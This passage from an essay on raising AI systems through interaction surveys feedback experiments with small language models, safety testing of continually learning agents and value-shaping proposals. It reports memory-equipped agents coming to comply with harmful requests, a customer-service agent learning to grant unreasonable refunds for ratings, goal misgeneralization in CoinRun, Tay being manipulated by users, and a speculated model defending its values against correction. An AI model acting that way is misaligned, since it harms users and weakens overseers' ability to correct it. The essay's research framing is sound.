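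| Parent stays on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The figures for acknowledgement are too small to distinguish from chance. Rewarding replies on the same topic may have backfired because parents often repeat a child's mistaken sentence in corrected form. Such a reply stays very close to the topic, so the reward would favour mistakes.

This experiment is better designed than the storytelling one because the programs that judged grammar had not supplied the parental rewards, and the researchers repeated the training with different random starts. It suggests that ordinary conversation contains a usable signal about grammar even when parents never correct their children's errors. However, none of the parental rewards reliably improved the model's choices on minimal pairs. A reward aimed directly at grammatical errors did, so the training method could produce such an improvement. The model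 may have learned to make more frequent use of constructions it already handled well, without learning new ones. Liu and colleagues caution that the minimal pairs overlap only partly with the mistakes children make, and want tests built around those mistakes.

### Demonstrations and second attempts

Unlike a score, a demonstration shows a student model what a better answer would have been. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave a student pretrained on 100 million words a fragment of a telephone conversation to continue. A larger model rewrote the student's reply, and the student learned to prefer the rewritten version. After five rounds, the student's replies were more grammatical and coherent, but human judges still found them poorly worded, long-winded and inappropriate.

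The student also scored higher than the base model on BLiMP, at 75.7 percent against 70.5 percent. This gain is hard to attribute to the teacher, because a student taught in the same way but built to handle longer stretches of text scored only 55.6 percent.

Salhan and colleagues also tested the popular idea that a teacher should work slightly above the pupil's level. A second teacher raised the difficulty of its language over five stages, from elementary to near-native, and in another run lowered it over the same stages. The students' average scores on the competition's tests were nearly identical. However, this teacher changed the difficulty on a fixed schedule, whereas a good parent responds to what the child has just shown it can do.

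Larger models can use a teacher's comments immediately, through in-context learning. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, had 13 models act as both students and teachers on mathematics, programming, linguistic puzzles and the ARC Prize Foundation's original grid puzzles. Each student had up to ten attempts at a problem. As a control, students also retried without feedback, so that gains from retrying would not be attributed to the teacher. In mathematics, retrying alone raised the success rate by 20.7 points, while retrying with feedback from each student's best teacher raised it by 36.9. Across the four kinds of problem, retrying alone produced 43 to 56 percent of the gain achieved with the best teacher.

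The student also mattered much more than the teacher. Differences between students explained at least 77 percent of the variation in improvement, and differences between teachers explained at most about 12 percent. Models that were better at solving problems were often worse at teaching. Since the weights stayed fixed, these results don't show what a student would retain later. But they do suggest that using feedback is a skill a model needs before feedback can help much. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a way to train this skill. The student practises on problems with checkable answers, a teacher comments after each failure, and the student's reward depends on eventually getting the answer right.

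This may explain why feedback has helped small models less than expected. A child who hears "Mommy eats too" already knows that her mother is talking to her and what the topic is. A model trained on 10 million words can't interpret a correction, so researchers reduce the correction to a number, which loses most of its content. GoodAI's contestants faced the same difficulty when their agents could interpret little besides rewards.

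### Changing only who controls the data

None of these studies of small language models held the data fixed and changed only who controlled it. The interactive student models received extra practice, extra computation or text from a much larger model, and any of these might help without interaction. A language version of the three-learner test for the virtual chick chamber would settle the question.

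Two students would start with different random weights and read the same text. The first would then write stories, and a teacher would correct each one. The second would receive the same stories and corrections in the same order, and make the same number of updates. It should also write as many stories as the first, without receiving corrections on them, so that both use equal computation for writing as well as learning. A third student could use the same total computation on ordinary text alone, to show whether the corrections help more than additional text.

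The learning rule must not favour either student. The reinforcement learning that Mayer Martins and colleagues used assumes that a model is learning from its own attempts, so the second student would be at a disadvantage for a purely technical reason. Both students could instead learn to prefer each correction to the original, whoever wrote the original. People, or a model that took no part in the training, should do the final judging, and the tests should include new sentences that probe the errors the students actually make. The researchers would need many pairs, because effects in this field are often smaller than the differences between runs.

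If two students have read the same texts, they will probably make similar mistakes, so corrections for one would suit the other almost as well. The researchers could therefore repeat the experiment with pairs that had read increasingly different texts. If control over the data matters because it matches lessons to the learner's weaknesses, the first student's advantage should grow as the two students' weaknesses diverge.

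If the student trained on recorded lessons did as well throughout as the student taught interactively, interaction would be valuable only as a way of producing good data. A developer could pay to teach one model, save the corrections, and train every later model on them. If the student taught interactively reliably did better, each new model would need its own lessons, and the developer would have to pay for a teacher's time again.

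## Whether a system that keeps learning can be predicted

If lessons matched to each learner work best, developers will have a reason to let their systems keep learning after release. That would make safety testing harder, because current methods depend on the model staying fixed. Testers ask the model for dangerous instructions or put it in simulated jobs where it could cheat, and count how often it misbehaves. The developer then releases the same weights they tested.

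A frozen model can still surprise people, because users type things no tester thought of. But its tendencies stay the same, so a result from March still holds in June, and testers can reproduce any fault users find.

### How long a test result lasts

Suppose a system keeps learning, and each update has a 0.1 percent chance of altering any given behaviour that testers have checked. The chance that the behaviour is still unaltered after $n$ updates is $0.999^n$, which gives

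$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

A system that updates every hour makes 1,000 updates in about six weeks. If it passed tests of 200 behaviours at the start, about 74 of those behaviours would be unchanged by then, and nobody would know which ones.

The calculation assumes that updates are independent and that every behaviour is equally likely to change. If half of the behaviours never changed and the other half had a 0.2 percent chance of changing at each update, about 57 percent would survive. Changes might also come in clusters. If each update had a one in a thousand chance of altering every behaviour and otherwise altered none, the average share surviving would still be 37 percent, but there would be a 63 percent chance that every behaviour had changed. The calculation also counts harmless changes and improvements as changes.

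If testers repeat the whole set of tests every 100 updates, and the developer reverses any harmful change, only about 10 percent of the results are out of date even just before a retest. But each retest takes many trials. To be 95 percent confident that a system misbehaves in fewer than 1 percent of cases of some kind, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure, because $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. For 200 behaviours, that is about 60,000 trials, which testers would run once for a frozen model but every four days for the hourly learner.

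Freezing a system's weights does not guarantee that it can be predicted, because other parts of it can still change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes four parts of an agent that can change: the model's parameters, its memory, its tools and skills, and the workflow that connects them. The survey recommends checking safety whenever one of these parts changes and again when the agent uses the changed part. By this standard, an assistant with frozen weights still changes when it saves notes about its work, because the notes become part of its memory.

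### Reasons to expect better predictions

Some researchers think a machine raised like a child would be easier to predict than a language model, partly because its teachers would know everything it had been taught. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argue that a general AI would start out ignorant and fairly harmless, and would be unlikely to consider using skills in which it had no training. They expect its developers to notice if it began to acquire resources or learn about warfare. Yet they write that "we cannot predict the middle-to-long term behavior" of such a system, even with its full source code. Their argument supports close supervision rather than predictability, and they report no experiment.

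Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, had a more detailed plan for this supervision, which Kumar (2016) describes in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*. The machine would start from a small seed of code and make very small, reversible changes to itself, keeping those that worked in practice. After each stage, its teachers would test what it had understood, then move on, teach the stage again or go back to the design. The teaching and testing methods still had to be developed. GoodAI's competition tried staged teaching the following year, but no agent completed the curriculum, so the competition did not show whether an agent that did would be predictable.

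Another reason is grounding, the connection of words to perception and action. In a statement carried by Neuroscience News, the OIST group suggested that a machine that learned the word "suffering" through a body would attach more emotional weight to it than a language model does, and would better understand the effects of its actions. Their experiment used a robot arm that moved coloured blocks, so it did not test the claim about suffering. It is more plausible that a robot with practice at pushing things will knock fewer of them over. That would reduce accidents, but it would not make it much easier to predict what the robot will try to do.

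The claim that small models are easier to inspect has better support. *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024), which makes this claim, represents language with a short list of numbers that researchers can plot. Tinker and colleagues made similar plots of their crane robot's response to commands halfway through training and at the end, and found that an orderly structure developed gradually. They also had the robot imagine a whole trial from its first observation, which shows what it expects to happen. But they did not use the plots to forecast which commands a robot would get wrong. The plots may also be clear because the robot knows only 17 words and phrases.

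Other researchers look to the brain for ways to make AI safer. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* gives the example of an image model that correctly labels a photograph of a chihuahua until someone adds noise too faint for people to notice. The model then confidently calls the dog a microwave. If engineers knew why people are not fooled, they could perhaps build machines that behave more reliably in new situations. The essay acknowledges that neuroscientists poorly understand the relevant mechanisms, so the idea is a proposal for research.

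The last claim is that people can correct an interactive learner as soon as it goes wrong. In DeepMind's playhouse, human corrections improved an agent's skills. Correcting an agent's goal is a separate problem, and researchers have used a simple video game to study whether continued learning can do it.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels generated by a program, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When they put it in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

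This is goal misgeneralization, in which a learner stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one intended. An agent that fell into the lava would also miss the coin, but from a lack of skill. Langosco and colleagues consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than a lack of skill, because a capable agent can do much more damage.

The training could not distinguish the two goals. If $R_{\text{coin}}$ rewards reaching the coin and $R_{\text{end}}$ rewards reaching the end of the level, then for any policy $\pi$ on the training levels,

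$$J_{\text{coin}}(\pi) = J_{\text{end}}(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. More practice on the same kind of level would not help, because every attempt earns the same under both. Which goal the agent learns depends on which is easier for its network to pick up, and running right seems to be easier than recognising a coin.

Someone who knows the curriculum can therefore tell which goals the agent could have learned, but not which one it did learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following colour even though shape fitted its training equally well.

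More varied training can fix the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a DeepMind paper that repeated the experiment, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. But when Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within an area near one corner of a maze, the agent kept heading for the corner until that area was quite large. So a designer can't easily tell in advance how much variety is enough.

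The CoinRun agent was frozen when it failed, so freezing doesn't prevent goal misgeneralization. But testers who move the coin need to find a frozen agent's fault only once. An agent that keeps learning could pick up a new wrong goal after the test, or lose an old one. *CoinRun* (2023) gives an example of an agent losing a wrong goal. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the altered levels, against 55.50 percent for a baseline, and the difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent, which kept learning on the altered levels without any reward, came to pursue the coin. This is the best evidence that continued learning can make an agent behave more as its designers intended, though it comes from one game and a method designed for this kind of problem.

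### Order, curiosity and users

When a system learns from its own experience, the order of that experience may have a lasting effect on what it learns. Suppose a robot keeps an estimate of how well an action works, starting at 0, and moves it halfway towards each new result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Two successes followed by two failures take the estimate to 0.5, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.19. Two failures followed by two successes leave it at 0.75. If the robot reviews the action after these four tries and permanently drops any action with an estimate below 0.3, it never tries the action again in the first case but continues with it in the second.

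Similar differences have appeared in real experiments. Oudeyer's robot dogs ran the same program on the same kind of play mat but learned different things. In Tinker and colleagues' test with swapped commands, success ranged from 5 to 90 percent across ten robots, so a tester who examined only one would have had little idea how the others performed.

Curiosity makes a robot harder to predict, because a curious robot is rewarded most for situations it cannot yet predict, and its developers may well lack data on the same situations. The crane robots knock things over, which does no harm in a simulation, but a developer would want to know about it before putting such a robot in a kitchen.

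Users can also teach a system things its developer never intended. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft introduced Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Tay was posting offensive messages in less than 24 hours, and that the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised two days after the launch. Microsoft had tested Tay under a variety of conditions before the release, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown*. Lee said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the one that a group of users carried out together.

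Testing clearly failed to anticipate how the public would use Tay, but it is less clear how much Tay learned. Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it both parroted their words and added them to its vocabulary. A chatbot that does not learn from users could also parrot them. Only adding the words to its vocabulary, if that happened, would have made Tay more offensive to people who had not asked for offensive replies.

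### Agents whose safety declined

Recent experiments measure the problem better, without needing hostile users. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a memory of their past tasks, all of which were harmless. On each new task, the agent retrieved up to three relevant entries and added them to its prompt. The weights never changed. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful requests before and after they gained this experience.

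| Model | Harmful web tasks, before → after | Harmful household tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% → 23% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

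Some of these increases are small enough that, taken alone, they could be due to chance, but every model got worse on both sets of tasks and on a third set. Being safer at the start did not reliably protect a model. Claude had the lowest rate and the smallest rise on the web tasks, but the second-largest rise on the household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the memories' content. Nearly all the memories are examples of completing a task, so they make the agent more likely to act when it should refuse. For instance, instructions for lighting something are harmless in most households, but not in response to a request to start a fire. To rule out the effect of a longer prompt, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In a version where agents gathered memories as they worked, GPT-4o's rate on the web tasks rose from 37 to 51 percent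 with the memories, but only to 38 percent with the extra instructions.

The agents did not recover with more experience, and in runs of more than 800 steps their safety kept declining. Adding memories of refusing harmful requests helped, but the agents then refused some harmless ones too.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger decline in a programming agent built on a Qwen model. The agent solved ordinary programming problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it found. Afterwards, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused had fallen from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share for which it produced working harmful code had risen from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

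The timing of the decline also matters for deciding how often to retest. In models that trained themselves on problems they had invented, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. In a simulated customer service agent with a memory, safety was stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60, so a tester who checked at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Between those rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and drawn the lesson that refunds earn high ratings.

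Simple remedies only partly worked. When Shao and colleagues told the programming agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9 percent. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original rate.

Developers may miss such declines if they look only at averages. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that average performance can improve while some agents get much worse. It recommends testing each update on independent tasks, limiting the size of changes, keeping old versions and watching the worst cases. But rejecting an update may leave an agent following a rule that no longer applies. Agents can also lose useful abilities as they change. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports this for all four parts of an agent that can change.

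### Checking updates before they take effect

A developer could vet every update before the system keeps it, but a good update and a bad one can look the same. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test world where an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Two updates both get the agent there with the same score and number of moves, but one makes it knock the sushi out of place. A checker that uses only the score and number of moves has to give both updates the same verdict, no matter how someone adjusts it.

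For each proposed update to an agent, the DoppelVet method looks for an alternative that gets exactly the same results but behaves visibly differently. It runs both from the same starting point, and a language model judges whether the proposed one is riskier. The model judges the pair twice, in opposite orders, because the order can affect its answer. If the search finds no suitable alternative, the agent stays unchanged.

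In the test worlds, an agent went through ten rounds of updates. Without DoppelVet, its behaviour got worse at some point in 30.39 percent of runs. With it, this happened in 0.43 percent, and none of those runs ended in a worse state. That is a large improvement, but small risks add up over a long life. If the risk stayed at 0.43 percent for every ten rounds, and each set of ten were independent, then after 1,000 rounds

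$$1 - 0.9957^{100} \approx 35\%$$

of agents would have got worse at least once.

The method was also less accurate on more realistic customer service conversations. Given one harmful and one harmless update, it would rate the harmful one as riskier about 83 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent in the test worlds. It must be able to replay a situation exactly, which is usually possible in software, but a robot that has dropped a cup can't repeat the drop precisely. Still, DoppelVet shows that developers can make a changing system much safer without freezing it, at least when they have the resources to check every change.

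### Byrnes on a sudden jump in ability

Checking every change also takes time, and Steven Byrnes thinks there may be very little. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that brain-like AGI could go from seeming irrelevant to far exceeding human ability in two years at most, and perhaps in a single training run.

He argues that the design of the human cortex must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. From this he concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found and that language models lack. He guesses that once someone finds it, a machine running on about one gaming graphics card could learn to think as well and as fast as a person.

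He also puts the training at a thousandth of the computation that language models needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so this would be $2 \times 10^{22}$. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second each, would need

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{22}}{10 \times 10^{15}} = 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 23 \text{ days}$$

at full speed. Byrnes expects a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could afford this, so a government that monitored only giant data centres would miss most of them.

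Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but Byrnes thinks they then approach a ceiling. A brain-like system would have to start from nothing, so by the time it could do anything impressive that language models can't, it would already have nearly everything it needed. Developers could then add more simulated neurons, run it faster or make copies. Byrnes guesses that getting from that first impressive system to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research.

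Such a system would be hard to test even if people tried, because it might fail a test of some dangerous ability and learn it later. Byrnes thinks a group with a large lead and good secrecy could slow the process to allow testing, but only by months. Bieger and colleagues were reassured by the idea that no AI would go from harmless to a threat to humanity in a single step, but Byrnes thinks one might come close to doing so.

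### Objections and replies

One objection to Byrnes's view is that somebody would have found such a powerful method by now. He accepts that such breakthroughs are rare, but replied in 2025 that nobody had yet solved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize, and that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. The comparison shows only that a simple idea can stay undiscovered for a long time. Byrnes relies on the cortex as evidence that there is one to find.

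Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that people would build weaker, less efficient versions first. These would need large computing clusters, and developers would combine them with language models, so progress would be more gradual. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He adds that language models also have a simple core, which would fit in a 30-page guide, but still took many years to develop.

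Byrnes replies that adding imitation would probably hold a brain-like system back. A person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, while a language model learns to produce the remark in similar contexts. Byrnes's claim seems too confident, since AlphaGo beat a champion after starting from human games. AlphaGo Zero later succeeded without human games, which supports his view of the final result, but people still had a year's warning from the earlier program.

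Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain may therefore depend on about 20 separate innovations, and a machine with only a few of them would be a weaker AI that people could study. Byrnes answered that a machine with parts missing would not yet do anything impressive compared with language models.

That answer may be right, but it makes his claim less alarming for testers because it allows for a long period in which brain-like systems exist but are worse than language models. Monty and AXIOM could be early examples of such systems. Researchers could use that period to practise testing systems that keep learning, if they start before the systems become impressive. Byrnes himself wants test methods ready before then. His figures for computing power and research time are guesses, as he says, but a developer doesn't need to believe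 them to see the value of preparing early.

### Measurements that would decide

Most of the claims for and against interactive learners could be tested with forecasts. Researchers could raise ten copies of a developmental learner on the same lessons in different orders, and train ten copies of a conventional model to the same level of skill. Forecasters would then state the probability $p$ that each copy will do a certain thing in a new situation, such as going for the coin after someone has moved it. The score for each forecast would be

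$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the copy does it and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and lower is better.

Some forecasters would have the full record of lessons, some would be able to inspect the model's internal variables, and some would have neither. If the record improved forecasts more for the developmental learner than for the conventional model, a known curriculum would be an advantage. The same comparison would test how much inspection helps, and repeating it with larger models would show whether inspection still helps as models grow.

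The researchers could then freeze half of the copies and let the rest keep learning from different users. The important number is how many updates it takes for half of the tested behaviours to change. At 0.1 percent per update, this is about 693 under the earlier assumptions. The researchers should report the worst copy as well as the average, and check whether a fault that a teacher corrected is still gone 1,000 updates later.

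To help settle Byrnes's disagreement with Greenblatt, developers of brain-inspired systems could publish a different measurement, how much computation each new version needs to reach a fixed level of skill. Steady improvement over many versions would support Greenblatt, while a long period with little improvement followed by a sudden large one would support Byrnes. In the second case, testers would get the evidence too late to make much use of it.

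## Whether good values can be raised instead of added afterwards

If testers may get little warning of what a learning system will do, the values it acquires while it learns matter more. Children give some grounds for hope, because they acquire values while they acquire abilities. A toddler who learns how to hit also learns that hitting makes people cry, and usually hears the word "share" when somebody else wants the same toy. Developers of language models mostly give a model its abilities first, through pretraining, and adjust its behaviour afterwards.

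There are two main proposals for changing this. One is to rewrite the pretraining data to teach values from the start. The other is to build in drives, such as pleasure at other people's happiness, from which values could grow as the system gains experience.

### Training data with a narrator

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, compare today's alignment training, which is meant to give a model good goals and conduct, to putting lipstick on a pig. They think training capabilities first and values later is a historical accident. Early models were weak, so developers worked on making them more capable, and most people began to worry about values only once the models were powerful. The resulting values are shallow, so users can get around them with a clever prompt and further training can accidentally erode them.

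Aydin and colleagues would change the text used in pretraining in four ways:

- **A first-person perspective.** Instead of the bare text of *Moby-Dick*, the model would get a narrator who mentions that he is reading the novel today, followed by the novel.
- **Lived experience.** An encyclopedia article on forestry might become a lesson from a kind grandfather, who explains how to look after a forest and why it matters.
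- **Social interaction.** The narrator would take part in conversations as a student, friend or relative.
- **A sensible order.** Simple definitions of honesty would come first, then historical cases of corruption, then hard dilemmas in journalism or medicine.

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to write like thousands of different authors, and the right prompt can make it write like any of them. Aydin and colleagues hope that a single narrator would become the model's default character. The narrator's values would be part of everything the model learned, so its skills might be hard to use against those values.

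This is still static training, because the conversations are scripts and the grandfather's next line is the same whatever the model predicts. Turing's child machine would have had a teacher who reacted to it. Aydin and colleagues say they do not want to train models as interactive agents from the first token, since a model needs basic language first. If their method works, it will be evidence for a particular kind of data, not for learning through interaction.

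Nobody could rewrite trillions of words by hand, so an existing language model would have to do it. That model would have the same superficial, added-on values that the method is meant to replace. Aydin and colleagues answer that current models misbehave mostly when someone attacks them, and nobody would attack a model that was rewriting text in a closed setting. This addresses attacks, but a model can also have faults that appear unprovoked. If the rewriting model tended to flatter people, it could write flattery into millions of pages.

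### Comments from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) tested part of this idea. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of 35 principles on subjects such as honesty, harm and privacy. A language model then read 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of a pretraining collection, and wrote a short first-person comment on each in light of the constitution. A classifier had flagged some of these documents as harmful, and the researchers added an equal amount of harmless text so that the model would not associate moral reflection only with harmful material.

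The comments average about 53 tokens, so together they contain

$$51.4 \times 10^6 \times 53.4 \approx 2.7 \times 10^9 \text{ tokens},$$

which is about 0.55 percent of the 500 billion tokens used in training. Each comment interrupts its document at a random point, after a marker that later opens the assistant's turn in conversations. The intention is for the model to learn a character with definite values during pretraining, and for post-training to make that character the assistant.

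The researchers trained five models with 3 billion parameters each. Two received no comments, and one of these also did not learn from the harmful documents. A third had comments throughout pretraining, a fourth had them only in the last stage, and a fifth had both. The researchers then gave all five the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, in which the answers also followed the constitution.

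In one test, each model had to choose among four actions, only one of which agreed with the constitution, without seeing the constitution. The model with comments throughout pretraining chose correctly 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.2 percent for the model without comments. Another test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, such as whether an AI should report faked results it discovers in a trial of a life-saving drug. The model with early comments chose the misaligned option 18.2 percentage points less often than the model without any.

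The model that received the same comments only at the end of pretraining improved little on the constitution test and not at all on the dilemmas. This is the best evidence so far that the timing of moral lessons matters. The comparison is imperfect because the late comments replaced the usual final stage of pretraining, and the models that received them lost a little general ability.

The researchers had also run the experiment with a smaller model and less text. The table shows the advantage of early comments over no comments, in percentage points.

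| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution, all questions | 11 | 11.5 |
| Constitution, hard questions | about 6 | about 18 |
| Fewer misaligned choices in dilemmas | 2.2 | 18.2 |

Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit on harder tests grows with model size. That would be important if it held for much larger models, but they tested only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

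Late comments worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. A developer who mainly wants a model to refuse dangerous requests may therefore not need to start early.

### How much the comments did by themselves

Early comments made little measurable difference before post-training. On a version of the constitution test for models that cannot yet hold a conversation, the model with early comments scored 52.1 percent and the model without them scored 49.3, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap in misaligned choices was also only 2.8 points. Most of the benefit appeared after both models went through the same post-training.

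The post-training also had to suit the character. When Minder and colleagues used the same prompts but kept the original answers from public datasets, the extra improvement on the dilemmas largely disappeared. Early lessons therefore made one kind of later training work better, but did not replace later training.

Some of what the model learned early did carry over directly. The researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a given principle, then asked the model questions for which that principle was relevant. It still cited the missing principles at 21 percent of its usual rate. The model without early comments never cited them, but it had never come across them. The test also measured only whether a model cited a principle, which is much easier than acting on it.

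The early advantage was fairly durable. After further training on chemistry lessons, all the models made worse choices, but those with early comments still did best on both tests of values. But their resistance to harmful requests held up no better than the other models'. On one set of direct requests, compliance rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the model. Mixing a few thousand of the original safety examples into the chemistry lessons prevented most of this damage.

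The model without comments did best in dilemmas about whether an AI should accept correction from humans. This result covers only part of one test, but it should worry people who want values to be hard to remove. A model with firm values might defend them against its developers, which would be dangerous if the constitution contained a mistake.

### Doubts about the differences

When the team posted early results from the smaller model online, a reader pointed out that the difference between the models with early and late comments was not statistically significant. The difference came mainly from one set of persuasively worded harmful requests. The model with early comments never complied with these, while the one with late comments complied 6 percent of the time. That set has 50 requests in the full paper, so 6 percent would be three requests. The researchers agreed that such tests were too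 easy to reveal a difference between the models. In the full paper, they no longer claim that early comments protect better against jailbreaks.

The difference on the constitution test is more solid. With 678 questions, its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.667 \times 0.333}{678} + \frac{0.552 \times 0.448}{678}} \approx 0.026,$$

or 2.6 points, so the gap of 11.5 points is more than four times as large as its standard error. But this calculation covers only the luck of which questions were on the test. Minder and colleagues trained one model of each kind, and different random starting weights might have produced a larger or smaller gap.

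The tests also measured the probabilities that a model gave to each option, which are rather far from behaviour. The researchers compared these probabilities with the options in different positions because the models, when asked to pick a letter, chose whichever option came first about 95 percent of the time. A preference measured this way might not persist through a long task in which the model has to act.

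The experiment gives some support to the first-person perspective in model raising. The smaller model scored about the same on the constitution test with third-person comments as with none. But the comments appeared in ordinary shuffled web text, so the experiment did not test an ordered curriculum or scripted social life.

### Values that a program can check

A model that has absorbed values from text cannot show anyone exactly what they are. Drechsler and Plump would therefore combine model raising with values written as rules that a program can check. Each rule has a priority. In their example, protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respecting autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. For every possible action $a$, the program counts the violations at each priority $\Pi$:

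$$V_\Pi(a) = \sum_{i:\,\pi_i = \Pi} v_i(a)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the priority of rule $i$, and $v_i(a)$ is 1 if action $a$ breaks that rule and 0 otherwise. To compare two actions, the program finds the highest priority at which their counts differ and selects the action with the lower count.

Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is hiding. Telling the truth violates the rule about protecting life, while lying violates the rule about truthfulness. The highest priority at which the two actions differ is 100, the priority of protecting life, so the program selects the lie without anyone having to write an exception for such cases. If two actions have the same violations at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide, and a teacher could turn the case into a new lesson. Developers can also make a rule strict. The program then rejects any action that breaks that rule if another available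 action breaks no strict rule.

All of this depends on a correct description of the situation. An assistant might either frighten a customer into buying insurance or give her the facts and let her decide. The program selects the honest approach if frightening her is described as manipulation, but the two actions tie if it is described as ordinary persuasion. The program leaves the hard part, recognising the manipulation, to another system. Drechsler and Plump accept this limit and compare it to proving that a computer chip's design is correct, since the proof cannot cover errors in the description of the design.

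The yes-or-no labels also make small risks hard to handle. Nearly every car journey puts someone's life at slight risk. If that counts as a violation, the program would choose any number of lies over one short drive. Otherwise, someone has set a threshold that doesn't appear in the list of priorities. Drechsler and Plump mention thresholds and uncertainty as possible extensions.

Formal Raising presents the comparison program and proposes using its verdicts to produce training examples and feedback, but does not raise a model with it. The method is a clear way to write values down, but nobody knows yet how well it would teach them.

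### Innate social rewards

Steven Byrnes thinks a good upbringing would not be enough to give brain-like AGI good values. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes from birth, and some of those animals later mauled someone. Byrnes concludes that human children have innate drives, which chimpanzees lack, that make certain social experiences rewarding. In his theory, these drives belong to the brain's built-in steering subsystem, so the learning subsystem cannot pick them up from kind parents.

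Byrnes describes two research paths. In "controlled AGI", developers decide what the system should want, such as to design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and try to shape its motivation to match. In "social-instinct AGI", they would work out which innate drives lead people to be kind, and build edited versions into the machine. They would not know its exact goals in advance, but they would trust the process that produced them. Byrnes recommends working on both paths, because nobody knows whether either is feasible and because the two could be combined. He is more hopeful about social instincts, because such drives sometimes do produce kindness in people.

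In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes focuses on two drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" makes them enjoy the good opinion of people they admire, and over time it leads to pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or want to pick fights.

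He thinks either drive would be dangerous alone. A powerful machine with only sympathy might put everyone on a heroin drip, since that would make them feel good. A machine that only wanted approval might flatter people, or alter their brains to make them adore it. The desire for approval can restrain sympathy by giving the machine an interest in social norms and in what people want for themselves, but only if the two drives are balanced correctly.

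An invented example shows why the balance is difficult. Suppose the machine scores each action as $R = wS + A$, where $S$ is the sympathy reward, $A$ is the approval reward and $w$ sets the strength of sympathy.

| Action | Sympathy $S$ | Approval $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flatter people | 0 | 4 |
| Give real help | 2 | 3 |
| Drug everyone into bliss | 10 | −5 |

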